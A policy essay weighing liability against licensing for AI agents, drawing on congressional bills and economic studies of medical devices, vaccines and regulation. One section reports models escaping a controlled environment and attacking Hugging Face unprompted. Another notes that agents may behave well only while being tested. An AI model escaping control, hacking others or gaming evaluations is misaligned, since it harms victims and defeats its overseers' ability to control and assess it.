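Two proposals in Congress would help victims sue developers directly, without relying on customers to pass the cost back to developers. One of them, Hawley and Murphy's bill, would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, as Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking.

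The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes a US Senate bill that sets different standards for operators and developers. An operator would be liable if it knew that its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking.

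The developer's standard is easier for a victim to meet, because "should have known" covers carelessness as well as deliberate risk-taking. So a victim might lose against the business that gave an agent its instructions but win against the company that built it. The standard is also tougher on developers than the "reckless design" standard that, according to Roll Call, Hawley announced before introducing the bill.

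The bill should therefore encourage developers to add safeguards against hacking, but it probably wouldn't make them give up agents, because the liability it imposes is still a form of negligence. The bill also covers only hacking, and an agent can do a lot of damage with access its owner gave it.

Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It was still a draft in October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*). Third parties have not signed the developer's contract, so its liability cap should not bind them. The developer could still ask its customers for indemnities, but would bear the loss if those customers couldn't pay.

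If only developers were liable, their customers could become less careful. A business might give an agent unlimited access to its bank accounts if the developer had to pay for most of the harm to others. The developer would then have a good reason to restrict that access, for example by requiring a person to approve large payments. In the running example, this would move customers from the full agent to something like the agent with checkpoints. The developer is well placed to do this because it can change the product for every customer at once.

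### Developers that run their own agents

Sometimes the developer deploys the model itself. OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled environment and attacked Hugging Face without human direction, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. OpenAI had built the models and was running them, so it was both developer and deployer. Under Hawley and Murphy's bill, a victim of such an attack could presumably sue the company under whichever standard was easier to prove.

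The same is true of a developer that uses agents for its own research. The deployer is less clear when agents are sold to the public but run on the developer's servers, as with OpenAI's Dots. The developer operates the computers and the user gives the instructions, so a court might treat either or both as the deployer.

A law that held only deployers liable would encourage developers to let other companies run their agents. In the example, a developer with $400 billion would face $4 billion a year in expected liability if it ran the agent itself. If it licensed the agent to small businesses with $50 million each, it would owe nothing directly, and the businesses' combined expected liability would be only $0.5 million. The agent would be just as dangerous, and victims would collect far less. Ringleb and Wiggins found signs of a similar shift when companies moved hazardous work to small firms.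 Aguirre's rule removes most of this advantage by making the developer liable whether or not it runs the agent.

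## What liability has done to research in other industries

Aguirre expects liability to change what companies research as well as what they sell. Economists have measured both effects in a few industries, most of them medical. For example, when DuPont stopped supplying implant makers, those makers patented less, while DuPont's own research continued as before. But DuPont sold only a raw material, and an AI developer is more like the maker of a finished medical device, whom patients can sue over the device's design.

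### Medical device makers under litigation

The best evidence on such companies is a 2024 study by Galasso and Luo of 45 leading device makers in the American market from 1995 to 2020. They sorted the firms' products into 2,089 categories, such as pulmonary valves, and recorded whether each firm had applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) each year to sell anything new in each category. They then matched the applications with 37 large groups of lawsuits, in which federal courts had combined claims about the same device. The groups involved 16 of the firms and 215,483 claims.

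In a year without litigation, a firm had a 37% chance of applying to sell a new product in a category that led to lawsuits. During litigation, that chance fell by about 40%, to roughly 22%. Galasso and Luo compared each firm with its own record in the same category at other times, and used categories without lawsuits to adjust for general trends. The drop came quickly, lasted throughout the litigation (about seven years on average), and disappeared around the second year after it ended.

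Other firms selling in the same category also introduced fewer new products, though their decline was half as large as the defendants'. The defendants did not slow down in neighboring categories, and they introduced slightly more products in more distant categories within the same medical specialty, perhaps because they had moved staff and money there.

The defendants' patenting did not fall during litigation and may have risen. A larger share of their patents dealt with safety or product failures, and that share returned to normal once the litigation ended. So the lawsuits held back new products much more than they held back research.

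Applications stayed low until the end of even the longest cases, by which time some safer designs should have been ready, so long development times are probably not the whole explanation. Galasso and Luo think the firms held back redesigns because they worried that plaintiffs could use them in court, a worry that strict liability should reduce.

The devices that firms introduced during litigation later had fewer reported malfunctions, injuries and deaths, and a smaller share of the reports were serious. Devices introduced after the litigation did better still. This is encouraging, but Galasso and Luo had no data on how often doctors used each device, so a device may have few reported injuries because few patients received it.

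### Two accidents of regulation

A dangerous device might attract lawsuits and also lose sales, and the lost sales would give its maker a separate reason to introduce fewer products. To isolate the effect of lawsuits, Galasso and Luo used two features of American regulation that made some firms more likely to be sued for reasons largely unrelated to their sales.

The FDA normally publishes reports of injuries and malfunctions involving medical devices, and plaintiffs' lawyers search them for potential cases. But from 1999 to 2019, it let the makers of about 100 types of device send summaries to a separate, unpublished database, which received 5.8 million reports. Two devices with equally bad records could therefore carry different risks of a lawsuit, depending on where the reports went. Only the public reports made litigation more likely.

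Firms had some choice about using the hidden database, so those that used it might have differed from the rest in other ways. Galasso and Luo therefore repeated the analysis based on whether a firm was likely to know about the program, instead of whether it actually reported through it. The FDA had first told the makers of 12 types of device about the program, and many other firms apparently never heard of it.

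The second was the Supreme Court's decision in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), which barred patients from using state law to challenge the approved features of a device that had passed the FDA's most demanding review. Lawsuits over such devices then fell compared with those over risky devices that had gone through a lighter review.

Both methods confirmed that litigation reduced new products, by an estimated more than 40%. But only 28 of the 2,089 categories had any litigation, so all the estimates depend on a small number of products. When Galasso and Luo compared only very similar devices made by the same firm, the effect was half as large and only marginally significant. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size.

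### The threat of a lawsuit

Firms can also change their research before anyone sues them. The device study can't measure this, because every firm in it faced the threat of litigation. Galasso and Luo note in a summary of their work that earlier studies of the threat alone linked it to more research and patenting.

The first such study, by the economists Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in 1993, compared what large American manufacturers paid for product liability insurance in the 1980s with what they spent on research. Liability was associated with 15% more research relative to company size when liability costs were average, but with less research when they were very high. The relationship was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which suggests that firms were trying to design products that led to fewer claims.

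This evidence is weaker than the device study because, as Galasso and Luo explain, it comes from comparing different firms over a short period. A company that invents many new products may pay more for insurance because insurers don't know how safe they are. In that case, research would raise insurance costs, rather than the reverse.

But the running example produces the same rise and fall. Suppose nobody has yet invented the safeguards that would cut the agent's yearly risk from 1% to 0.1%, and they would cost $5 billion a year to operate. The table shows what the invention would be worth to a firm at different levels of liability.

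| Share of the harm the firm expects to pay for | Best product without the safeguards | Yearly profit from that product | Yearly value of inventing the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | agent | $30 billion | nothing |
| 20% | agent | $20 billion | $4 billion |
| 36% | agent or tool | $12 billion | $11.2 billion |
| 60% | tool | $12 billion | $10 billion |
| 100% | tool | $12 billion | $8 billion |

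The invention is worth most at 36% liability, where the firm would otherwise switch to the tool. Above that level, more liability only reduces what the firm could earn from the safer agent.

The bottom rows only partly fit Aguirre's prediction. The firm sells the tool, as he expects, but it would pay up to $8 billion a year for research into safeguards that let it sell agents again. Liability would have changed the product but also given the firm a new reason to study agents. The firm would abandon that research only if it thought the safeguards were impossible or too expensive to invent.

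### When doctors are liable

Liability can also influence research through the people who use a product. *Tort Reform and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2016) studied limits on damages for pain and suffering, which reduce what doctors can lose in malpractice suits. Twenty-five states introduced or removed such limits between 1985 and 2005. If liability mainly discouraged invention, inventors in states with limits should have become more productive.

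Instead, they applied for about 14% fewer patents on medical instruments, or about four fewer a year in a typical state. Most of the decline came after five years. Patents on non-medical measuring instruments did not fall, so a general slump in invention is unlikely to be the reason.

Galasso and Luo argue that doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that helps them avoid mistakes. When the law reduces that fear, doctors buy less of this equipment, and inventors lose customers. The details fit this account. The decline was greatest in fields with frequent malpractice claims, such as surgery and orthopedics, and small in dentistry and optics. The number of the most and least valuable inventions, judged by how often later patents cited them, did not fall significantly.

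The effect was very local, which is harder to explain. Companies sell medical devices across the country, so a limit in one state should also have discouraged inventors elsewhere, but Galasso and Luo found little sign that it did. They point out that practicing doctors help to invent about a fifth of medical devices and may respond to conditions where they work. AI developers sell the same models everywhere, so their response probably would not be local.

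Businesses that are liable for their agents' mistakes might still behave like the doctors. They could buy software that monitors the agents, or pay more for a model that makes fewer errors. Either purchase would encourage research on safer agents but do little to encourage research on tools.

### The radiation scare

In October 2009 a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. It had used the wrong scanner settings. News coverage made patients and doctors more worried about medical radiation in general, although the liability rules had not changed.

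Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, found that patents on radiation safety then more than doubled relative to other patents on the same kinds of machine. Manufacturers also introduced more new products, mainly ones with prominent safety features. Some improvements were simple, such as alerts about high doses. Others revived a long-neglected method of constructing images, which was slower and gave poorer images but needed much less radiation.

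After the accidents, doctors ordered fewer high-radiation scans, but hospitals replaced or upgraded their scanners sooner. Manufacturers could therefore make money from safety even as people used the machines less. Besides customers' worries, fear of future lawsuits and pressure from Congress may have contributed.

Galasso and Luo also model when a scare like this increases research overall. If much safer designs are possible, the new safety research outweighs the research companies drop on risky products. If products are already nearly as safe as science allows, total research falls. CT scanners had a lot of room for improvement, and AI agents probably do too. A frightening accident might therefore lead to more research on agents, mostly to make them safer.

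But the people hurt in Los Angeles were the hospital's own patients. Customers would have less reason to pay for safety after a scare about AI agents that harm strangers.

### Vaccines and light aircraft

In the 1980s, several companies stopped making childhood vaccines for the American market. *What Spurs Production and Innovation in the Vaccine Industry?* (Kim, Demir and colleagues, 2023) reports that lawsuits against three makers of the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine rose from 4 to 73 between 1980 and 1984, and the average claim rose from $10.8 million to $46.5 million. Production costs were also rising, and vaccines earned little compared with other drugs. By 1986, only two companies still made the diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine. The polio vaccine and the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine each had one maker.

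That year Congress created a fund that compensates people injured by childhood vaccines, using a tax on each dose. In return, it protected manufacturers from most lawsuits over injuries they could not have avoided. The law offers a way to study what happens to research when liability falls.

In *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (2004), Finkelstein studied this law and two policies that increased demand for vaccines: a 1991 federal recommendation that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and a 1993 decision that Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, would pay the full cost of flu shots. She compared the diseases that these policies affected with 26 others. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added about 1.2 more.

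That figure combines all three policies, so it does not measure the effect of liability alone. Finkelstein's data suggest that the liability law's effect varied by disease.

| Disease | Policy | New trials per year, 1983–86 | New trials per year, 1996–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough | less liability | 0.5 | 2.25 |
| Diphtheria and tetanus | less liability | 0.25 | 2.75 |
| Polio | less liability | 0.5 | 0.75 |
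| Measles, mumps and rubella | less liability | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis B | recommended for all infants | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| Flu | Medicare coverage | 0 | 3 |
| Average of 26 other diseases | none | 0.09 | 0.6 |

Trials for polio and MMR vaccines grew less than trials for diseases that none of the policies covered. The large increases in the first two rows partly reflect the same trials, because Finkelstein counts a trial of a combined vaccine once for each disease. Scientists were also developing a whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects at the time, so companies might have run many of these trials anyway.

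Finkelstein found no clear increase in patents or animal testing, which come before clinical trials. The policies seem to have done more to encourage companies to develop existing ideas than to look for new ones.

Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of the liability law separately, using data from 1980 to 1995. Production of the vaccines they counted as protected rose by about 4 million doses a year relative to other vaccines, but the number of clinical trials did not rise significantly. Medicare coverage of hepatitis B and flu vaccines had a larger effect. It added as many as 20 million doses and about three trials a year for each type of vaccine.

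However, the "other vaccines" in their comparison include separate measles, mumps, rubella and tetanus vaccines, which the 1986 law also protected. If those vaccines benefited too, the comparison understates the law's effect.

Cessna stopped making small piston-engine planes in 1986 and blamed the cost of liability, although a recession and a large supply of used planes had also hurt sales. It continued to build business jets. In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small planes more than 18 years old, and two years later Cessna resumed small-plane production with updated versions of its old designs.

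### When companies improve a product and when they drop it

Companies improved their products when they knew how to make them safer and still expected to profit from them. CT scanner makers, for example, already had a way to make their scanners safer but had neglected it for years. Companies were more likely to leave a market when claims were large compared with profits and they did not have a much safer version ready to sell, as happened with vaccines.

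Aguirre's prediction requires companies to respond differently, by developing more limited products because those products carry less liability. None of these studies measured such a switch. The closest evidence is that device makers introduced slightly more new products elsewhere in the same specialty, but those products were not necessarily simpler or less capable.

Vaccines and small planes also show that a company can leave a market and later return. Cessna resumed making small planes after a decade. An AI company that withdrew its agents could keep the trained models and much of the expertise, so it might offer them again within months if Congress relaxed the law.

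### How far the comparison with AI goes

Manufacturers can make an artificial hip safer without changing what it does, and a surgeon who distrusts one model can usually choose another. Removing an AI agent's autonomy, by contrast, would take away a large part of what customers pay for. Companies could make agents safer while preserving autonomy, for example by making the model more reliable or limiting which accounts it can use. The experience of device makers suggests that companies would try these improvements first. They would have to give up autonomy only if these measures failed or cost too much.

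Research on AI is also harder to divide between the product that the law penalizes and its substitute. Suppose the firm in the example spends $7 billion a year making its models more capable in general, which improves both the agent and the tool, and $3 billion on research into long tasks that only an agent performs. If liability made the firm sell the tool instead of the agent, it would still have reason to continue the general research. It would redirect at most the other $3 billion, and it might keep spending that on long tasks if it used agents internally. Device makers similarly kept up their patenting while they introduced fewer new products.

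Lawsuits could affect a larger part of an AI company's business than of a device maker's. The average firm in the device study sold products in roughly 74 categories at a time, so litigation over one of them didn't affect most of its work. An AI developer may build nearly everything it sells on a few models. A lawsuit over one of those models could disrupt the whole company, but the company would also lose much more than a device maker by waiting seven years to release a replacement. Competition would push it to keep releasing models during the litigation.

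Victims of AI agents may also be harder to identify, because someone whose data has been stolen may never learn that an agent was involved, whereas a patient with a failed hip implant can find out who made it. The FDA's hidden database suggests that this matters, since reports that lawyers could not see did not lead to lawsuits. If AI companies report incidents only to the government, and it keeps the reports secret, liability will have less influence on what the companies build. But publishing the reports could make companies more reluctant to file them, which is why American law generally keeps mandatory reports about medical devices out of civil trials.

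Finally, device makers faced a regulator as well as lawsuits. After the Supreme Court limited lawsuits over the riskiest devices in 2008, the FDA could still refuse to approve a dangerous one. American law requires no comparable approval before a company sells an AI agent.

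## Whether liability needs licensing behind it

A licensing requirement applies before anyone is hurt. When the FDA refuses to approve a device, it does not have to prove who caused an injury or find out whether the manufacturer can pay. Aguirre would start with liability and add licensing later, because a legislature could adopt liability sooner. If liability is too weak to stop the most dangerous agents, that order leaves them unchecked until licensing begins.

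### Shavell's four questions

Economists usually compare liability with regulation using a test from *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983). The result depends on whether firms or the government know more about a risk, whether the firms could pay for the harm, whether they might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability works well when firms know more than the government. Regulation works better when firms can't pay or victims won't sue.

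The table applies the test to a general-purpose agent and to a narrow tool, such as a program that reads X-rays.

| Question | Autonomous general agent | Narrow tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer knows the system better, but nobody can measure the chance of a rare disaster | Usually the developer or the professional who uses it |
| Could the developer pay? | Not for the worst disasters | Usually |
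| Might it escape a lawsuit? | Yes, if victims cannot trace the harm to an agent | Less often, because the victim can usually find out who used the tool |
| What would licensing cost? | Little compared with the harm, since only a few companies build the most capable models | A lot, since there are thousands of products |

For the agent, the second and third answers clearly favor regulation. Cost is a weak objection to it. Reviewing agents at $500 million a year would cost 1% of the $50 billion in expected yearly harm in the running example. Lawsuits cost nothing until someone is hurt, but then they are expensive. In a 2008 survey, Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive.

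The hardest question is whether developers or officials know more about the risks. A developer knows far more about its own model than any official does, but it may underestimate the danger. An authority that received incident reports from every developer and intelligence about how criminals use AI might also know things that no single company does.

For most narrow tools, the test favors liability. Shavell gives the example of someone cutting down a backyard tree that might fall on a neighbor's garage. No authority could know much about that tree. A regulator would likewise know little about a program that schedules deliveries for one warehouse.

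But some narrow tools badly fail Shavell's test, which depends on how large the harm is and how easily victims can trace it. A program that designs viruses could be narrow and passive, and so fall in Aguirre's lighter tier. If a terrorist used it, the damage could exceed anything its developer could pay, and investigators might never learn which program had helped. Autonomy is only a rough guide to the size and traceability of harm, so a licensing law should probably cover some tools that graded liability would treat lightly.

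### Using both

Most dangerous industries face both regulation and lawsuits. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell explains when it makes sense to use both. Each firm in the model knows how much harm it could do. The regulator knows only the overall range, so it must set one safety standard for everyone, which is too strict for the safer firms and too lax for the more dangerous ones. Liability lets each firm adjust its care to its own risk, but firms take too little care if they might escape a lawsuit or cannot pay in full.

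Suppose two AI firms each have a yearly accident risk of 0.01e^(−x) after spending x billion dollars on care. An accident would do $500 billion of harm at one firm and $1.5 trillion at the other, and the regulator can't tell which is which. The best standard, used alone, would require each firm to spend $2.3 billion on care. The table shows the average yearly cost per firm, including care and expected harm.

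| What each firm could pay, and the chance that victims sue | Liability alone | Standard alone | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion, 100% | $3.16 billion | $3.30 billion | $3.16 billion, with no standard needed |
| $1.5 trillion, 70% | $3.23 billion | $3.30 billion | $3.19 billion, with a standard of $1.6 billion |
| $400 billion, 100% | $3.89 billion | $3.30 billion | $3.30 billion, with a standard of $2.3 billion |

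In the second row, the standard stops the less dangerous firm from spending too little, while the threat of lawsuits makes the more dangerous firm spend more than the standard requires. The regulator can therefore set a lower standard than it would need if nobody could sue. In the third row, liability adds nothing, because neither firm would spend more than the standard requires to avoid losing $400 billion.

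AI developers fall in the third row for a trillion-dollar disaster. For smaller harms, such as a break-in at another company, they are closer to the second row, because they could easily pay but the victim might not sue. The same developer may therefore need a strict safety standard to prevent catastrophes, while lawsuits provide much of the deterrence against ordinary accidents.

Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, argue that a regulatory minimum can usefully supplement liability when uncertainty about the negligence standard makes a firm spend too little on care. The firm knows no court will accept less than the minimum, so it expects courts to demand more care on average than it would without one. This argument does not depend on firms going bankrupt or victims failing to sue.

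One firm in the earlier example expected a standard between $0.3 billion and $4.3 billion and spent about $2.1 billion. A regulatory minimum of $1.3 billion would raise its spending to the efficient $2.3 billion, even though it was already spending much more than the minimum.

A minimum does harm if uncertainty is already making firms overspend, because it pushes their spending even higher. (Kolstad and colleagues' argument also needs one more mild assumption, which Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998) supplied in a comment on the paper.)

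In a 1987 version of the paper, Kolstad and colleagues used genetic engineering as their example of a technology where nobody knew what courts would require. They suggested relying on regulation alone when victims have no chance of winning in court, which may happen when a harm is so new that its effects are unclear but might be catastrophic. The worst risks from agents fit that description fairly well.

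### Approval before research pays off

The models above are about how carefully a firm acts. Aguirre also wants to change what firms research, and licensing could affect that more than liability does. In the running example, the agent adds $18 billion a year to the firm's profit, and research into the long tasks that only an agent performs costs $3 billion a year. For a firm with $400 billion to lose, liability reduces the gain to $14 billion, so the research is still clearly worthwhile. If the firm instead needed a license and thought it had only a 15% chance of getting one, the expected gain would be $2.7 billion, less than the research costs, and the firm would stop the research.

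This works only if the license covers more than sales. An agent the firm could never sell would still be worth $8 billion a year to its own researchers, enough to justify the $3 billion. Aguirre's licensing rules would cover this internal use, because a developer would need approval before training a full agent.

In *Incentives to innovate and social harm*, Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2011) call this effect on research average deterrence and distinguish it from marginal deterrence, the effect on how firms use their inventions. In their model, research may lead to something harmful, and the government can do nothing, punish harmful uses afterward, or require approval under a lenient or strict policy.

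If fines can be as large as necessary, the best policy is to do nothing when harm is unlikely enough and otherwise to impose penalties that rise with the danger, which is close to graded liability. Limited liability changes this result by capping fines. Penalties and lenient approval then work equally well when expected harm is moderate, but strict approval is best when harm is likely enough.

In a 2009 version of their paper, Immordino and colleagues concluded that governments should regulate innovative industries more gently than others, because harsh rules also discourage useful research. That warning is sensible for most research, but Aguirre wants to discourage research on full agents, so a government that agreed with him would have less reason to be gentle.

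A 2023 model of AI regulation by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles assumes that developers and regulators are very uncertain how much an algorithm will harm outsiders. Neither required approval nor required testing produces the best outcome by itself. If testing is cheap, combining required tests with liability comes close, even when developers have limited liability. But testing is less dependable for advanced agents, because an agent that recognizes a test may behave well only until its release.

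Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022), in *Regulation with experimentation*, study a firm that runs costly experiments before deciding whether to begin an activity. If it goes ahead, it keeps learning and withdraws the activity if enough bad news arrives. They compare liability with rules about approval and withdrawal. They recommend liability for activities that bring few benefits to outsiders, because it discourages excessive experimentation, but would shield activities with large benefits to outsiders from liability. Where the government requires approval, they find that it should grant approval leniently.

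Lenient approval is much safer if a firm can withdraw a product in time. A developer can switch off an agent that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. An agent might also cause a disaster before any smaller harm alerts people. I would not rely on the recommendation of lenient approval in either case.

### A gap-filler or the centerpiece

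Van der Merwe and colleagues disagreed with Weil on the same questions. They see tort law as a gap-filler, while Weil replied to them in 2024 that it should be the centerpiece.

Weil starts from the economics of pollution. AI companies impose risks on other people without paying for them, and the usual remedy is to make the companies pay. A carbon tax works well because every ton of carbon dioxide does about the same damage. An AI tax would be hard to set because nobody can say how much danger a particular decision at an AI company adds. But once an AI system has hurt someone, Weil thinks a court can often trace the harm to the companies responsible.

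Van der Merwe and colleagues doubted that tort law could deal with very large harms. Weil's answer is to award punitive damages for near misses, as described earlier. He accepts that juries would struggle to estimate the risk of a catastrophe, but points out that regulators would have to make a similar estimate when deciding how strict to be. They would also have to make it earlier, before a failure had revealed something about the system's faults.

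This is a good reply to the claim that regulation avoids the need to estimate risk. But a jury gets its better information only after an accident, while a licensing authority is meant to act before one. The authority's rough estimate is therefore more useful if the first accident might be the catastrophe.

Van der Merwe and colleagues worried that strict liability might discourage innovation. Weil replied that strict liability, properly applied, discourages only projects whose risks exceed their benefits, and that regulation would hold back more innovation for the same reduction in risk. He argued that regulators are good at making companies adopt established safety practices but can't easily make them look for better ones, which a company has a reason to do if it has to pay for every accident.

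Weil conceded that courts might develop the law too slowly and that some developers might ignore the threat of liability. He proposed that legislatures write the liability rules in advance and require insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy enough cover nor set aside enough of its investors' money would not be allowed to deploy its system.

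Weil calls this requirement a hybrid of liability and regulation. In practice, it would be a license that an insurer grants. The advantage is that the insurer loses money if it approves something dangerous, whereas an official may lose nothing. But no insurer could cover a $5 trillion disaster, so the legislature would have to accept a much smaller policy or effectively ban the system.

Weil also rejects nuclear power as a model. Engineers know how to make reactors safe, he writes, but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe. He argues that no set of rules could guarantee safety, "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. He treats this as a reason to make developers bear the risk. It is also a reason for licensing, because an authority can refuse permission until someone shows that an agent is safe, even if the authority doesn't know how to make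 it safe.

### The cases Weil concedes

Weil admits that punitive damages for near misses could fail if a catastrophe came without smaller accidents first, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents did little to prevent large ones. He sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but says they might justify other policies.

Liability also does little to prevent harm caused by races between developers. In Weil's example, Meta publishes a model, and Chinese companies learn from it and get closer to the leading developers. Under pressure to hurry, OpenAI takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. Meta helped cause the harm, but no court would plausibly hold it liable. Weil thinks this may call for direct regulation of open models, and he suggests antitrust exemptions and international agreements to slow races more generally.

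Weil also accepts that companies may be unable to protect their models from hackers working for a foreign government, however much they would have to pay. He would consider security rules for the most advanced models, along with direct help from the government. In his shorter article on the limits of liability, he makes a further exception for safety research. A company that discovers a better safety method cannot easily stop others from copying it, so it gains only part of the benefit. He suggests prizes and public money for this research.

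After these concessions, the two sides disagree much less about the most dangerous agents than their papers' titles suggest. People want to license such agents mainly because disasters might come without warning, and because races might cause those disasters. Weil's case for putting liability first is strongest for systems that fail often and visibly, and whose makers can pay for the damage.

### The case against licensing

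A licensing authority might make poor decisions because it knows less than the companies. But for very dangerous products, even an ignorant authority can be better than none. Suppose some agents have a 1% yearly risk of causing the $5 trillion harm and others have a 0.1% risk. Each earns $30 billion a year, and the tool that would replace it earns $12 billion. Net of expected harm, the more dangerous agents each cost society $20 billion a year, while the safer ones are each worth $25 billion.

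If the licensing authority couldn't tell dangerous agents from the rest, refusing every agent would be better than approving every one, provided more than 29% were dangerous. If half were dangerous and the authority judged 80% of applications correctly, the average gain would be $14 billion a year, compared with $12 billion from refusing them all and $2.5 billion from approving them all. These figures leave out what customers gain beyond the price they pay, so they make refusal look somewhat better than it is. Mistakenly approving a narrow tool does little damage, so an authority that couldn't tell which tools were dangerous would mostly be a hindrance.

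Licensing can also be slow. A six-month review would cost the firm in the example $9 billion in extra profit from the agent. If every competitor had to wait as long, none would fall behind the others, and the delay might relieve some of the pressure to hurry. But foreign developers would gain six months. The authority would also have to decide which updates need a new review. If every small change needed one, companies might delay fixing dangerous faults.

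Regulators may also become too cautious, because the public blames them for accidents but rarely notices the benefits of a product they refused. Weil thinks this happened to nuclear power. He writes that American rules have almost entirely stifled its development since they became stricter in 1974, although it has been much safer than coal or gas. This is a serious failure for someone who wants cheap electricity, but Aguirre would think an authority that almost never approved a full agent was doing its job, at least until someone could show that such agents were safe.

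The opposite danger is capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the industry it oversees. An AI authority would need staff who understood advanced models, and most such people work for the companies or might want to later. Large developers might also welcome expensive licenses that kept smaller rivals out. If AI companies gave the government 5% of their shares, as Altman has reportedly suggested, the government would be licensing firms it partly owned.

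The damage from corruption depends on how strict the licensing rules are. *Corruption and the regulation of innovation* finds that corruption makes lenient approval more harmful, but can sometimes help under strict approval by correcting firms' tendency to invest too much. This result comes from one model and is a poor reason to tolerate corrupt officials.

Companies can also influence liability law. The Illinois bill that OpenAI supported would have protected developers from many lawsuits over mass casualties. A legislature that would create a weak licensing authority might just as easily pass a weak liability law.

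### What Washington is considering

The Trump administration has chosen to rely on lawsuits instead of new rules. Stanciuc quotes Treasury Secretary Bessent telling Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". According to Eastland, Trump rejected new safeguards and said the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand.

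The administration is relying on existing law, which is mostly negligence, although Bessent's statement sounds like strict liability. The administration would depend on liability more than Weil would, but in a much weaker form than he wants. By Shavell's test, this is a poor way to prevent disasters whose damages developers cannot pay, though it may work tolerably well for ordinary accidents with narrow tools.

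Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would use both liability and regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes what aides and others told Reuters about it. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. Cruz has said the negotiators are working on catastrophic risks that involve biological or nuclear threats.

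A power to block a model is weaker than a license because the developer can proceed unless the government objects, rather than having to wait for approval. If officials had time to examine only half of all new models, the rest could go ahead under a power to block but not under licensing. A power that covered only releases would also leave companies free to use dangerous agents internally. Even so, it would be a large change from current policy, because the government could act before anyone was harmed.

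Much therefore depends on who tests the models, and the negotiators disagreed about this. Klobuchar said developers must work with government experts to verify and test their models. If the companies ran all the tests, the government would have to rely on the evidence a developer chose to provide when deciding whether to block its model.

The draft would also override state AI laws. California's ban on using an AI system's autonomy as a legal defense would be an obvious target. Most American liability comes from state tort law, so if the final wording covered ordinary tort claims too, Congress could weaken liability while strengthening regulation.

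The negotiators had not published any text by mid-September. Cruz canceled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might hold one. Any bill, including Hawley and Murphy's on hacking by agents, will lapse and need reintroducing if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### Whether a license should reduce liability

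A company that has spent months satisfying a licensing authority will want protection from lawsuits in return. American law sometimes grants it, as with medical devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review. More often, according to Shavell, a company that has complied with every regulation can still be liable.

Protecting firms from every claim once they meet the regulatory minimum would undo much of the benefit of using both systems. In the example based on Kolstad and colleagues' model, a minimum of $1.3 billion led the firm to spend $2.3 billion because courts might demand more than the minimum. With full protection, the firm would spend only $1.3 billion, and the yearly risk would rise from 0.1% to 0.27%. The authority could prevent this by setting the minimum at $2.3 billion, but it would have to know that this was the right amount.

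Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2009) offer a better argument for partial protection. *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* models courts that make mistakes, so that even safe firms face unpredictable lawsuits. Some of these firms then give up activities that would have benefited society more than themselves. A regulator can help by examining firms in advance, setting standards based on what it finds, and protecting those that comply. Schwartzstein and Shleifer conclude that compliance should sometimes rule out tort liability completely and sometimes only reduce the penalties.

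This argument fits a narrow medical tool better than a full agent. A tool that detects cancer earlier may benefit many people who never pay its developer, and a regulator can test it on past scans. The regulator would know much less about the risk of approving a full agent. Weil also argues that if AI research benefits outsiders, the government should pay for those benefits with grants or prizes instead of letting companies avoid paying for harm.

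Protection from lawsuits can also discourage a company from acting on what it learns after approval. Suppose a developer discovers a fault six months after getting a license that protects it. Withdrawing the agent would cost it $1.5 billion a month in extra profit and save it nothing in damages. The authority could revoke the license, but only if it found out about the fault.

A legislature could avoid this by protecting a developer only from claims about risks it had fully disclosed to the authority, and only until new evidence showed they were worse than expected. A developer that hid a fault would then lose its protection, which would partly answer the earlier worry that publishing safety research makes a company easier to sue. The license could also protect the developer only from punitive damages, leaving it liable for ordinary compensation.

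Even that protection should depend on the size of the harm. For a $5 trillion disaster, liability adds little once an authority has approved the agent. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, a firm with $400 billion to lose would expect to pay only $0.4 billion a year. Liability is much more useful for break-ins and other harms that the firm can pay for in full, so lawmakers would lose more by giving up those claims. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also supports keeping both systems for accidents that kill or seriously injure people. Damages cannot fully compensate the victims, and liability for negligence may not be enough by itself even if the company can pay.
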